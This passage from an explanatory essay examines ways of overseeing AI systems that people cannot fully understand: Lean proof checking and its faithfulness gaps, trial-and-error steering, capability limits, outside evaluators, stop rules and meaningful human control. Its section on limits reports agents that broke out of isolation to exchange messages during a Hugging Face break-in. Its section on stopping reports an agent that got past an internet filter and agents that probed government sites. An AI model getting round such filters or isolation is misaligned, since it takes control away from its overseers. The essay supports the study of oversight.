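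The others depend on human readers. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in one argument and revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*). Lean is good at catching a wrong sign, which people can easily miss in a text they can barely follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed notable to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

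### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but it can't check whether that statement matches the intended claim. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes this limit as the boundary of what we can trust.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For a hiking trail, this means that some point is at least as high as every other point. If an AI translates the theorem into Lean and swaps the order of "some point" and "every point", the statement becomes "for every point, there is some point at least as high". That is trivially true, because every point is as high as itself. Lean will accept a proof of it, and someone who reads only the theorem's name will think the AI has proved something important.

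*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such errors occur when AI systems translate university-level statements into Lean. One system could use Lean's error messages to repair its code, although repairing code until Lean accepts it can change its meaning. Lean accepted 87.2% of this system's 227 translations as valid code, but two AI judges considered only 57.7% of the 227 faithful to the original statements. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the judges' 67 rejections.

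Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, also graded translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 that Lean had accepted, but a closer review found errors in only four of them. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly checking its own work.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. This confirmed the theorem, but not the original argument.

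They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For instance, one estimate in the paper is stronger than the one the Lean code proves. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

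Proof checking therefore leaves people much less to read. They have to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions have the intended meaning, and that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. This requires someone who knows both Lean and the subject, but it is far easier than following the whole proof.

The method also works for some software. A bank could ask for a proof that its payment program never transfers more than an account contains. But nobody can write a formal statement that means "this applicant deserves a loan", so proofs can't settle most of the decisions that people want to contest.

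### Steering by trial and error

People can learn to steer some systems just by watching how they respond. *Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 22 pairs of players and a computer game. An AI moved a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it, while the players tried to get the cart to the correct side of a series of gates. One player could see the gates. The other controlled two circles that pulled on the cart, and bigger or closer circles pulled harder. Each pair had 30 minutes and was given no explanation of the circles or the AI.

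Surprisingly, a big circle on the left ended up sending the cart to the right. The circle first pulled the cart to the left, which tipped the pole to the right, and the AI then drove the cart to the right to catch it. Even so, 20 of the 22 players with the circles formed an idea of how the circles worked that helped them play. They talked about magnets, wind or gravity, and some of these ideas were wrong but still useful.

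The researchers count 14 pairs as successful. Six of these averaged only one to three gates in a row, while the best pair averaged 11. It is also unclear how much the steering helped, because no group left the circles alone and no group received an explanation. One of the weakest pairs passed 12 gates in a row on their first attempt, before touching the circles, and never again passed more than three.

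What the players learned may not have transferred well to new conditions. After winning a game and staying at the same level, they won the next one 21 times out of 48. After moving up to a level with more gates and new disturbances, such as wind or bumps, they won only 4 times out of 15. These samples are small, but we would expect a drop if people had learned what worked without learning why.

Trial and error is most promising when feedback is quick and mistakes do little harm, as with a household robot. A bank could also let loan applicants learn this way by offering an online calculator that shows the model's answer when they change their details. They could find out what would get them a loan without anyone explaining the model. Bank staff can't use trial and error to learn which refusals are mistakes, because they get no feedback on whether a refusal was right.

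### Limiting what a system can do

An operator can restrict what a system is able to do even if nobody can predict what it will do. Suppose a bank lets its model approve at most 200 loans a day, each of up to €5,000, and pays them out a day later, after an employee has reviewed the list. However badly the model behaves, it can't commit the bank to more than €1 million before somebody checks, and the bank can still cancel the payments. Simple software outside the model can enforce these limits, so the bank needs to understand only that software.

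The limits protect only against the harm the bank had in mind. They don't help people whom the model wrongly refuses. The bank can reverse a refusal later, but it can't give back the flat the applicant lost in the meantime. Other actions, such as sending confidential data to a stranger, can't be undone at all.

A capable system may also find a way around its limits. The agents that broke into Hugging Face should have been working in isolation, but they exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Yampolskiy considers restricted environments, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires at best temporary measures against a superintelligent system. For today's systems, temporary measures can still be valuable because they limit the damage while they last, and a breach clearly shows that something is wrong.

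### Relying on outside evaluators

Passengers can fly without understanding an aircraft because engineers and regulators have examined it for them. Outside evaluators can likewise examine AI systems on behalf of individuals. The evaluating institution still has to understand the system, and others need a reason to trust that institution.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical footing. Hindustan Times reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof secret while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Waiting should prevent some confusion, but until the release everyone else has to rely on five people. If they divided the pages equally, each would read about 230, but an error in one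 part can undermine all the others, so somebody has to understand how the parts fit together.

Evaluators also depend on what the company shows them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, according to Infobae. Successes alone don't show how far to trust the model's next answer. OpenAI has consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about its releases, but Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI formed the group itself. The group's advice may still be independent, but it is not the same as a mandatory inspection.

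An evaluator who understands a bank's model but can't change anything gives the bank's customers little control. They have more control if a regulator can order the bank to correct the model, even if no customer ever reads the regulator's report.

### Knowing when to stop

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training its most capable models, testing them and running them with tools. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused the other work. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links the pause to incidents over the summer, when agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume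 training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

On either account, OpenAI reacted to behaviour it could see was unacceptable. It could stop the training without knowing why an agent had behaved that way. Restarting safely requires more understanding, because the new safeguards have to prevent behaviour that the old ones didn't.

Many faults don't push the number being monitored past its limit. Suppose a bank normally refuses 30% of its 500 daily applications, and an employee has to switch off the model if there are more than 180 refusals in a day. Without any fault, chance alone will produce that many refusals about one day in 600. If a fault raises the refusal rate to 40%, the employee will notice on the first day about 96% of the time. But if a fault doubles the refusal rate for an ethnic group that makes up 5% of applicants, the average number of daily refusals rises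 only from 150 to 157.5. The total will stay within the limit on almost 99% of days, so the employee will see no reason to switch off the model.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for *meaningful human control*, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

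Neither condition requires anyone to follow the model's calculations or approve every decision. A bank's model might satisfy the tracking condition if its answer changed when the missed payments turned out to be somebody else's, but didn't change with the time of day the applicant applied. To check this, somebody has to either understand the model well enough to predict its answers in other cases or test it on them.

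The employee with the switch doesn't satisfy the tracing condition, because they don't know how the model is treating one group of applicants. The switch doesn't make the model satisfy the tracking condition either, because nobody uses it when it's needed. An engineer who monitored refusals for each group could tell the employee when to use the switch. Together they might then have meaningful control, even if neither could explain any particular refusal.

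Article 14 of the EU's AI Act leads to a similar answer. It requires providers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice when something goes wrong, interpret the output correctly and override it. They must also be able to halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems. A stop button meets only one of these requirements. But the Article doesn't demand a complete account of the model's inner workings, so good monitoring could do much to meet the others. The EU has postponed Article 14 for credit scoring until December 2027.

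The law can require a provider to make oversight possible, but it can't ensure that the overseer notices a fault. In the experiments on over-reliance, people were free to reject every wrong answer and still accepted many of them. A bank could therefore test its overseers as well as its model, by adding known faults to a copy of the model and measuring how long the overseers take to stop it.
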